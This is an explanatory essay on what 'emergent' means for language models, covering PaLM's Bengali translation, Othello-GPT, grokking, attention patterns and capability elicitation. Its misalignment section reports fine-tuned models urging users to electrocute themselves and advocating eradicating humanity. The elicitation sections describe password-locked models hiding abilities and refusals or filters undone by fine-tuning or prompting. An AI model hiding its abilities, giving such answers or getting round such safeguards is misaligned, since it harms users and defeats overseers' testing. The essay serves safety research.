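The best reply to Rogers and Luccioni is that their first reading is too absolute. If any related text counts as a basis for an ability, then a page of small sums in the training data is a basis for all addition, and nothing a language model does could be emergent. If only an exact copy of the test item counts, almost every new sentence a model writes is emergent. It is more useful to ask how much relevant material the model trained on, how closely it resembles the test, and how much worse the model performs when trained without it.

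Researchers can answer such questions when they control the training data. In the addition experiment described earlier, some small networks could add numbers longer than any in their training data. The researchers had trained them to add, so only the length of the numbers was new.

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, did something similar for translation in PaLM. Google had not deliberately included translation examples in the model's training data. The researchers used one program to find documents that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, and another to find pairs of sentences in them that meant nearly the same thing. Only 0.34 per cent of the documents and fragments contained such a pair, but that amounted to more than 30 million pairs. To check their quality, the researchers trained a separate French-to-English translator on 3.3 million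 of them. It scored 37.3 on the overlap measure BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

They then trained small versions of PaLM from scratch, removing more and more foreign-language text and replacing it so that the total amount stayed the same. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt:

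| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translated sentences | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No text mixing English with another language | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Without the translated sentences, the smaller model lost more than half its score and the larger one less than a tenth. (With five examples in the prompt, the larger model lost 3 points out of 30.) More surprisingly, the larger model could still translate to some extent after training on text filtered for English, but only for languages written in the Latin alphabet. The filter made mistakes, so some text in other languages remained. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of sparse evidence and of similarities between languages.

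These results concern average scores, so they do not trace particular outputs to their sources, which is what Rogers and Luccioni would like. But they do show that an ability's dependence on particular data can be measured and can be partial, so neither "trained to translate" nor "not trained to translate" describes the larger model well.

### Google's claim about Bengali

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* brought the use of "emergent" to mean "not trained for" to a wide audience. In the transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (CBS News), the correspondent Scott Pelley says that some AI systems are teaching themselves unexpected skills. His example is a Google program that adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google executive, adds that with very little prompting it can now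 translate "all of Bengali". CSET observes that no scientific definition of emergence ever included the idea that models teach themselves.

BuzzFeed News reported that the program was PaLM. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali as 0.026 per cent of the training data. That is about 200 million of the 780 billion tokens. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never claimed otherwise, and said it had trained PaLM to complete sentences in Bengali and many other languages, but not to translate between them or answer questions.

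Google's chief executive, Pichai (2022), had told a developers' conference that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". If that were true, its translation between the two languages would still be impressive. A month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, reported 43,046 such pairs in its training data. Their tools for finding the pairs made errors, but Pichai's statement would be false even if only one pair in a hundred were genuine.

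The spokesperson's narrower claim may well be true, but it is about what Google intended, which is Rogers and Luccioni's second reading. Mitchell's criticism went further. According to AIwire (2023), she accused Google of choosing not to know what was in its training data.

We do not know how much the Bengali pairs helped PaLM, because the researchers did not retrain the full model and their small models were too weak in the less common languages to show the effect. In those languages, which include Bengali, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged only 2.6 BLEU when translating into English without examples in the prompt, even when trained on all the data.

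The linguist Emily Bender asked how anyone could have tested the claim about "all of Bengali". When Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate English sentences into Bengali, using a standard prompt with no examples, about a third of its answers were not in Bengali. When the prompt used the Bengali name for the language, nearly all of the answers were in Bengali.

### Emergent misalignment

Since 2025 researchers have also applied the word "emergent" to bad conduct. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*,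 where misalignment means conduct at odds with what people want from the model.

Most studies measure emergent misalignment as Betley and colleagues did. They put open-ended questions to the model, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence but below 30 for alignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

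Such rates are hard to compare across studies. Some studies use fewer than ten questions, and Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that changing the judge or cutoff substantially changes the rate for the same answers. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general competence, and the resulting bad answers may look like misalignment.

Domingues and colleagues therefore define the effect more strictly. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the subject of the training data, the harmful content must also lie outside that subject, and a loss of capability must not explain the change. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice does not meet this definition just by giving more bad medical advice. When they test a model fine-tuned on insecure code, they leave out requests for malicious software. The definition makes "emergent" in the sense of "not trained for" testable,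 at least for fine-tuning, because the researchers know exactly which data they used.

They applied this definition to eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, using 3,202 test items that covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had become worse. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

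### Where the bad conduct comes from

The insecure code contained no advice about electrocution, but the pretraining data may well have contained villains, trolls and fictional murderers. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character, or *persona*, that the model had already learned to imitate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a direct test. As a network processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called *activations*. The researchers identified a pattern in these numbers that they associate with such a persona, and removed it throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent, so interference alone does not explain the drop. Adding the persona pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning,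 also made it broadly misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions, measured before fine-tuning, predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that fine-tuning builds on something already in the model. If so, the fine-tuning data did not train the model for emergent misalignment, but earlier training data may have. Other researchers think that the model picks up the intent behind the examples, or that the training process itself is the cause. According to Domingues and colleagues, the evidence for each account comes from different models and data, so nobody can yet test the accounts against one another.

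The effect may also be less stable than early reports implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that most of this apparent recovery came from differences in answer length in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

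Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with incorrect advice, with rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even with data in which each item looks innocent. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, describes a related finding, that a model can pick up violent tendencies from another model through training data that never mentions violence. This makes Rogers and Luccioni's first reading even harder to establish, because a search of the training data for violent text would find nothing even though the data caused the behaviour.

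Emergent misalignment is a *propensity*, something a model tends to do in given circumstances, not an ability. Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4o could presumably have written an argument for eradicating humanity if a novelist had asked for a villain's speech. Afterwards it offered such arguments in reply to ordinary questions. A test of whether the model could write the speech might therefore have missed the change, but a test of its answers to ordinary questions would have revealed it.

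## "Emergent" as a new internal organisation

The scale and untrained senses of "emergent" don't depend on what happens inside the network. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would call an ability emergent only if the network has formed new *coarse-grained* representations that are responsible for the model's success at a task. A coarse-grained description leaves out most of the detail but still predicts what happens next.

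Their main example is a fluid. To describe water molecule by molecule, a physicist has to track the position and momentum of every particle. Fluid dynamics instead predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden. In a language model, the parameters and activations correspond to the molecules, and researchers have to find out whether anything corresponds to bulk quantities such as pressure.

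Krakauer and colleagues read Anderson's "more is different" in this way, but their view is hard to reconcile with Bedau's weak emergence. They require a shortcut for predicting the outcome, whereas Bedau requires that it can be predicted only by running the simulation. The glider in the Game of Life is a good example of emergence in their sense but a poor one in Bedau's, because one short rule about its movement replaces a great deal of cell-by-cell calculation.

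### Five conditions and two kinds of system

Krakauer and colleagues hold that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these conditions are met:

- *Scaling:* adding more components of the same general kind produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- *Criticality:* the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation lends itself to a new description.
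- *Compression:* the system itself uses compressed representations, and becomes more accurate or efficient by doing so.
- *Novel bases:* the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements with which it can encode the regularities in its data.
- *Generalisation:* what the system acquires on one task helps it with different ones.

They do not say how many conditions are enough, but they are clear that a jump in performance is not enough. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop and then work perfectly, and nobody would call that emergence.

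They also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems from "knowledge-in" systems. In a knowledge-out system, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms interact, and nobody designed or selected it to do so. In a knowledge-in system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, much of the complexity comes from outside the system. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters to fit a vast body of human text, so the order in the model's answers may simply come from the text.

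Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence, but good answers are weaker evidence of it. Researchers have to identify both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism that produces it. Biologists can do this for a flock of birds, which avoids obstacles because each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them. If extensive training has in effect programmed the behaviour, Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call it emergent. They give no test for when this has happened, which is a problem in some of the cases below.

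### A game board inside a network

In the board game Othello, players change the colour of an opponent's discs by trapping a line of them between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. When they retrained the model without any games that began with one particular opening move, the figure was still only 0.02 per cent, so the model cannot simply have memorised games.

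Many sequences of moves lead to the same board, and the legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is. The board is therefore a coarse-grained description of the game so far. To look for it in the network, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. Linear probes had an error of at least 20 per cent on the squares, but adding a layer reduced it to 1.7 per cent. The probes with the extra layer had an error of about 26 per cent on an untrained network, so the probes alone could not explain the low error.

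The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead labels squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes using these labels were more than 99 per cent accurate from the end of the fourth of the network's eight layers onward. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven other language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello.

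A network may contain information that doesn't affect its output. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output showed a change to one square, then checked whether the model's predictions fitted the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Predictions unaffected by the change would have averaged 2.68 errors. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce. These results make it hard to accept Krakauer and colleagues' view that there is only weak evidence that the representation causes the predictions.

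They also question how compact the representation is. An analysis in 2024 suggested that Othello-GPT works out the board with a large "bag of heuristics". Singh and colleagues describe one such rule, which marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. A person would learn a single rule for trapping discs anywhere on the board, but this one works only for these particular squares. Singh and colleagues found that simple rules of this type describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. The remaining neurons probably take part in more diffuse calculations.

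The heuristics seem less damaging if we accept the comparison with fluids. Molecular motion is messy too, yet pressure still summarises it well. A coarse-grained description fails when two situations it treats as identical turn out differently. For Othello, this would happen if two sequences of moves led to the same board but the model predicted different legal moves for each.

This does happen in one version of Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a model trained on championship games, unlike one trained on random play, may treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.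 Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and have activations from which the board can be read, while probably relying on memorised patterns. The same network design may therefore meet Krakauer's definition or not, depending on its training.

### Addition on a circle

The Othello studies examined finished networks, whereas Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, followed a new organisation as it formed. They trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and soon got all of these right, but it failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training sums. Researchers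 call this delayed success *grokking*.

By analysing the parameters, Nanda and colleagues found that the network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines two numbers using a school identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

along with the matching identity for the sine, and scores each possible answer c by

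cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With a single value of k, the runner-up would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two answers reliably. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k, whose waves peak together only at the correct answer. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

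This is a clear case of a novel basis, since a few waves replace a table of thousands of sums. It formed in three stages:

| Epochs | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400–9,400 | The rotation method gradually takes shape | Still low |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Jumps to nearly 100% |

The last stage depends on *weight decay*, which keeps pushing the parameters towards zero during training. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorising does, so it eventually replaces memorising. The network was developing the new organisation for thousands of epochs while its test score did not reflect it, so a tester who relied on the score would have dated the change much too late.

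Detecting a dangerous ability in this way before it shows in tests would be useful, but the method can't yet do so. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to track only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that nearly all evidence of such early warnings is retrospective.

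The example also shows the gap in Krakauer's account of knowledge-in systems. The researchers trained the network to add but did not specify that it should use a circle. If training towards a target rules out emergence, this network does not qualify, even though it has just the kind of internal structure that the definition requires. It is more reasonable to count the rotation method as emergent and treat the training target as irrelevant, which makes the organisation sense independent of the untrained sense.

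### Attention patterns in language models

A network that only adds is very different from a language model. Baherwani and colleagues looked for internal changes in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies, called *checkpoints*, throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. The models had to copy a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continue a numbered list, and choose which of two people in a sentence received something.

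In a single training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is continuous, so an all-or-nothing metric cannot have produced the jump. The timing of the jump varied with the seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the tasks. Larger models learned them earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to copy the string.

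The jumps coincided with changes in *attention patterns*, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token. Components called attention heads produce these patterns. In the copying task, for example, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus, one on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied.

To test whether the patterns caused the improvement, the researchers recorded them just after a jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, without changing that checkpoint's parameters. Patching up to 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do much of the remaining work, but its heads were not attending to the right parts of the input. In separate experiments on artificial tasks, steering networks towards the right pattern let them learn almost immediately what they had otherwise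 failed to learn in 10,000 steps.

The main experiments behind these results tested each task with a single prompt. When the researchers gave the 410-million-parameter models several copying prompts, the jumps came at different moments, and the sets of important heads overlapped by only 23 per cent on average. That is more than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance, so the models do use some of the same heads across prompts, but a jump on one prompt does not mean that a model has gained a general ability to copy. All the models were also small and the tasks elementary.

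Barez and colleagues cite another comparison of training runs in which the timing was less erratic. Capabilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. They also describe an earlier experiment that goes further than patching. Some heads continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C A B" the model predicts "C". This normally takes at least two layers. When researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models acquired a capacity for in-context learning that they otherwise never develop. This is good evidence that the new structure produced the ability rather than merely appearing alongside it.

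### Small networks and closed models

The one-layer adding network would qualify as emergent, while a model with hundreds of billions of parameters might not. Rogers and Luccioni made a similar objection to the philosophers' notion of emergence, but theirs concerned networks that nobody can yet explain. Krakauer and colleagues require almost the opposite, a successful explanation in simpler terms, so they would regard a simple sentiment classifier that nobody understands as an unproven case.

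Even so, their definition does not single out large models either. They use this kind of argument themselves about *double descent*, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. They reject it as evidence of emergence because ordinary linear regression can show the same pattern. They can reply that they are defining a type of organisation, which small networks may have too. But then the word "emergent" in a report on a new model gives no reason to think that the model is unusually powerful or dangerous.

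In practice, this kind of evidence seldom exists for the models that matter most. Krakauer and colleagues concede that little is known about such structures in large language models, and they judge the evidence incomplete for all the main claims of emergent capabilities. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) adds that a few private firms build the most capable systems and give outsiders limited access to the models, data and experiments.

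A company deciding whether to release a model probably can't wait for this evidence. It doesn't need the evidence to know that the model can write malware, because a messy collection of heuristics could produce code that works just as well. Internal organisation matters more for predicting behaviour in untested conditions. The championship-trained Othello model did well in familiar games but broke down after a few unusual moves. Testing whether it treated identical boards alike would have given some warning.

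### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent *capability*, which their definition covers, from emergent *intelligence*, which means using coarse-grained representations internally to solve a broad range of problems. People often connect the solutions by analogy, as when physicists apply the inverse square law, with small changes, to gravity, electrostatics, sound and light. A calculator has many efficient procedures but cannot adapt any of them to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as doing "more with less", whereas a collection of separate skills does "more with more". In 2025 they thought language models showed emergent capability at best.

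Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human thinking would fail this standard. In a 1980 experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but when nobody mentioned that the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 people found it. Experts can be just as narrow. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and expert bridge players found it harder than novices to adapt to arbitrary rule changes.

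Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large store of specialised patterns, and that an "archipelago" of millions of narrow artificial experts should therefore count as general intelligence. The evidence shows that people draw distant analogies less often than the inverse square law suggests. But in one version of the tumour experiment, everyone solved the problem once the researchers told them to use the story as a hint. That supports another of Krakauer's claims, that a few words of instruction can reorganise how a person approaches a problem. Kilov also accepts that unifying laws in science are real cases of emergent intelligence, so the dispute is over whether they should set the standard for intelligence. The definition of emergent capability involves no comparison with people, so it does not depend on the answer.

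## "Ability" as success that the right conditions bring out

Calling an ability emergent presupposes that a model has it, and testers who agree on every score can still disagree about whether it does. GPT-3, for instance, was far better at four-digit addition when its prompt contained worked examples, and most researchers would credit it with the higher score. This judgment reflects a definition that the philosophers Harding and Sharadin state in *What is it for a machine learning model to have a capability?* (2024) and think practitioners already use: a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least some background conditions.

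On this view, one bad result proves little, because a different prompt might have worked. The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of answering any question correctly, but nobody would say it can do arithmetic. The conditions can be almost anything outside the network. In one study they cite, researchers raised language models' scores on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles just by changing how the software split the puzzles into tokens.

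### Why safety testers look for the best conditions

The definition suits safety testing, because someone who wants help with an attack will not give up after one refusal. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in a government laboratory trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax, then using a custom algorithm when it refused. Testers who stop sooner than an attacker would are likely to underestimate the risk.

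According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, testers therefore need to examine models at the upper limit of their abilities. The search for that limit is called *elicitation*. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The Institute cites research in which such techniques helped as much as using five to twenty times the training computation. So poor elicitation can hide a difference as large as the step between the two LaMDA sizes at which arithmetic scores jumped.

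*The Elicitation Game*, a study of these techniques, notes that people have often brought out abilities that a model had not shown before, sometimes long after its release. By then, a developer who has published the model's parameters cannot take them back. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore requires companies that sign it to elicit abilities thoroughly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), their methods must minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could do.

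If ability means success in some conditions, it is much easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Reliable success in one set of conditions is enough to prove the ability, but no number of failures rules out success with another prompt. *The Elicitation Game* describes models trained to hide abilities that a password reveals. If such a password were eight random lower-case letters, a tester who guessed a million of the roughly 209 billion possibilities would almost certainly report that the ability was absent, although by this definition the model has it. "The model cannot do X" can therefore only mean that nobody got it to do X with a certain amount of effort, and the statement is of little use unless the tester describes that effort.

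METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, warns in its *autonomy evals guide* that testers can also overestimate a model by wrongly treating some of its failures as spurious. For instance, a tester might blame a faulty tool for a mistake the model would have made anyway.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

Harding and Sharadin object that the definition is too generous. Suppose a user tells a model "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives 57, which is correct, but it has not added the two numbers.

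That prompt alone does not refute the definition, which requires reliability, because the model would get nearly every other sum wrong. But testers are free to choose how they turn questions into prompts. A script could work out each sum and put the answer in the prompt, so that 24 + 34 comes with "Whatever I ask, output 58". The model would then be right every time, so by the definition any model that can copy a number can add.

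No serious tester would do this with sums, but less obvious versions are easy to produce by accident. A prompt for a hacking test might name the line of code that contains the flaw. A prompt for a chemistry test might list the steps in the right order. The more testers search for prompts that work, the more likely they are to find some in which they have done part of the task themselves. (A model that has memorised the answers, or hits on them through a shortcut, can also succeed without the ability.)

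### A definition that includes trying

Harding and Sharadin repair the definition by adding a condition. Under their *conditional analysis of model abilities*, a model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following reliably holds across questions: *if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, then the model succeeds in doing X*.

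It adapts an idea about people, which goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1912, that a person can do whatever they would succeed in doing if they tried. Harding and Sharadin say, as shorthand, that a model "tries" to do X when this best explains its output. They do not mean that it has a will or intentions. On their account, an explanation is good if it correctly predicts what the model would have done given a different input. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted the short version, that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

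To find out whether a model is trying, a tester can change the input and look at the output again. The output should change if the alteration matters to the task, and stay the same if it does not. For 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 matters, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" does not. Here are five ways in which a model might respond:

| What the model does | Original answer | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Passes both checks? |
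|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Adds, but always gets one too few | 56 | 57 | 56 | Yes |
| Obeys "output 57" | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| Obeys "output a random number between 50 and 60" | 57 | Probably another number | Probably another number | No |
| Multiplies | 782 | 816 | 782 | Yes |

The second model tries to add and fails, so its wrong answers count against it. The obedient models' initial right answer does not count in their favour. Both checks are necessary, because a fixed answer stays the same under any rewording and a random one usually changes when the numbers do. A random choice among the eleven numbers will also repeat one time in eleven, so a tester needs more than one rewording.

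The multiplying model passes both checks, even though Harding and Sharadin want to count a model as trying to add only if addition explains its output better than alternatives such as multiplication. The tester therefore has to think of the likely alternatives and find inputs that distinguish them. Here, the tester could replace 23 + 34 with 24 + 33, because a model that adds would still give 57, while one that multiplies would go from 782 to 792.

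The tester needs similar care with the script that inserts answers. If the tester changes 23 to 24 and lets the script write a new prompt, the inserted answer changes too, so the output goes from 57 to 58 whether the model copies or adds. To detect copying, the tester has to change the sum but leave the instruction containing the answer unchanged.

### The five steps, with addition as the example

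Harding and Sharadin build this test into a protocol. Applied to addition, it would go as follows:

1. Decide what counts as success, and generate many questions, for example 1,000 pairs of two-digit numbers with their sums.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as a plain question, a prompt with worked examples and a prompt that asks for intermediate steps. Carry out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
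3. Put every question to the model and record its output.
4. Check whether each output comes from trying to add, using a test chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that do not.
5. Calculate how often the remaining outputs are correct. If the model succeeds reliably in at least one set of conditions, it can add. If there is no such set, it cannot.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 outputs pass step 4 in the first set of conditions, and 873 of those are correct. The model succeeds in 97 per cent of its attempts, whereas its score on an ordinary benchmark would be 87.3 per cent. In another set of conditions, only 20 outputs pass, and all are correct. That is a perfect score, but perhaps none of the 20 sums involves carrying. Harding and Sharadin advise against drawing conclusions about an ability from a narrow range of attempts.

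Step 4 also lets testers discard inconvenient failures as non-attempts, which is the danger METR describes. They can limit this risk by deciding in advance what counts as an attempt and applying the same test to right and wrong answers.

Separating attempts from successes helps to explain why some prompts work better than others. If a model never gets the right answer except by trying, then

share of correct answers = share of attempts × success rate among attempts

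Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples mainly make a model more likely to try the task, by making clear what the task is, while chain-of-thought prompting makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. GPT-3 scored 4 per cent on four-digit addition without examples and 25.5 per cent with them, but these scores do not show which of the two changed. If the model tried every question in both cases, the examples made it better at adding. If it tried every question only when given examples, and was equally good at adding in both cases, then it tried about 16 per cent of the questions without them (4 ÷ 25.5). Researchers would need to separate these possibilities at each model size to know whether the small GPT-3 models were really unable to add.

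### What belongs to the model and what to the conditions

Harding and Sharadin, too, use "model" for the network alone, which they identify by its parameters and design. They count everything else as conditions, including the software that cuts text into tokens and the developer's filters. They regard this boundary as largely a convention. If every evaluation holds some feature fixed, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model. If the surrounding software becomes very complex, they would treat the whole as a new model.

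The boundary matters most for tools. If a calculator counts only as a condition, then a network that can use one can multiply ten-digit numbers, even though the calculator does the multiplying. Many people would rather credit the network and calculator together. Either description is acceptable as long as testers report which one they used, because a customer may connect the same network to different tools.

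Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so by this convention it produces a different model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the old one. The evidence is stronger when less fine-tuning was needed, and Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the amount of computation required. This is a sensible way to handle the dispute over whether fine-tuning on mathematics problems reveals an ability or creates it. Success after a few minutes of extra training is better evidence that the original model had the ability than success after months, even if there is no exact cutoff.

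The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. HELM, a large evaluation project that began in 2022, gave every model the same prompts, partly because its developers saw prompting as part of user behavior. But a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model under its own best conditions, provided the model is trying to do the task.

### A model that never tries

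Philosophers have well-known counterexamples to the idea that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one that Keith Lehrer published in 1968. Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose one, so he is unable to take one.

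Harding and Sharadin argue that training a chatbot on people's preferences, which can teach it to refuse dangerous requests, usually leaves its underlying abilities in place. This training changes the model's parameters little compared with earlier training, and the usual methods penalise large departures from the original model. Further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. In their terms, the trained model tries less often but is no less successful when it does try.

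Most refusing models are therefore unlike Lehrer, because some prompt will get them to try, and a tester can then see whether they succeed. Only a hypothetical model that no prompt could induce to try would be like him. Harding and Sharadin concede that we would want to say training had removed that model's ability, although it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Their protocol would not settle the question either, because the tester would throw away every output at step 4 and have nothing to count at step 5.

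They could adopt an amendment that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed for human abilities in 2017. On that account, someone can do X if some action is "practically available" to them and they would do X if they tried to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves the crucial term unexplained. For example, the account does not explain why taking a red sugar ball is practically available to most people but not to Lehrer.

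Harding and Sharadin measure how available an action is to a language model by how likely the model is to produce some text that counts as performing it. Testers can estimate the probability that a model will produce a set of instructions, whereas nobody can measure how available a piece of candy is to a person. But somebody still has to decide how low the probability must be before the action counts as unavailable, and that depends on how many attempts a user can make.

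### Whether the mechanism is enough

Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, use a similar case to distinguish abilities from dispositions such as fragility. Betty is in a coma that prevents her from having any mental states but leaves intact all the mechanisms that would take her from one to the next. If she could somehow have the thought of adding 279 and 315, she would reach 594. She still has the disposition to add, but in an ordinary sense she is unable to, because she cannot start the process.

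The philosopher Michael Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to react to circumstances it cannot be in. On this view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, because it cannot fall. By the same reasoning, Betty has no disposition to add, and a model that can never try to write malware has no disposition to write it. Vetter and Jaster reject this reply because it is odd to think that a nail could take away a ball's bounciness.

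For safety purposes, the disposition may matter more than the ability in the ordinary sense. A questioner cannot wake Betty by rewording the question, but anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it. If the model refuses requests about malware but still has the knowledge, brief fine-tuning may be enough to bring it out. If training has erased the knowledge, the attacker has to teach the model again from scratch. Both models refuse every request before the fine-tuning, so a test that counts only answers would not distinguish them. Their developers should describe the two models differently, especially if they plan to publish the parameters.

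### Filters, boats and packing material

Outside interference can keep an ability or disposition from showing. A gymnast on a rocking boat may fall over whenever she attempts a handstand, but she still knows how to do one. A glass packed so well that a blow would not break it is still fragile. Philosophers call such abilities and dispositions *masked*.

Harding and Sharadin apply this to a filter that blocks every harmful answer before the user sees it. They say the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks the specific ability to produce them when deployed with that filter. The philosopher Randolph Clarke has objected to similar accounts of human abilities, arguing that if something beyond a person's control would stop them from doing something, there is an ordinary sense in which they can't do it. The distinction between general and specific abilities accommodates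 this objection, since the filtered model lacks only the specific one.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation as a change in what is being tested. A glass in a protective box is still fragile, and testers who want to know about the glass should not measure the glass and the box together. The paper advises safety testers to examine the base model thoroughly as well, because a strong enough shake can break the glass inside its box. On either description, a test with the filter on shows what customers can get, and a test with it off shows what they could get if somebody found a way past it.

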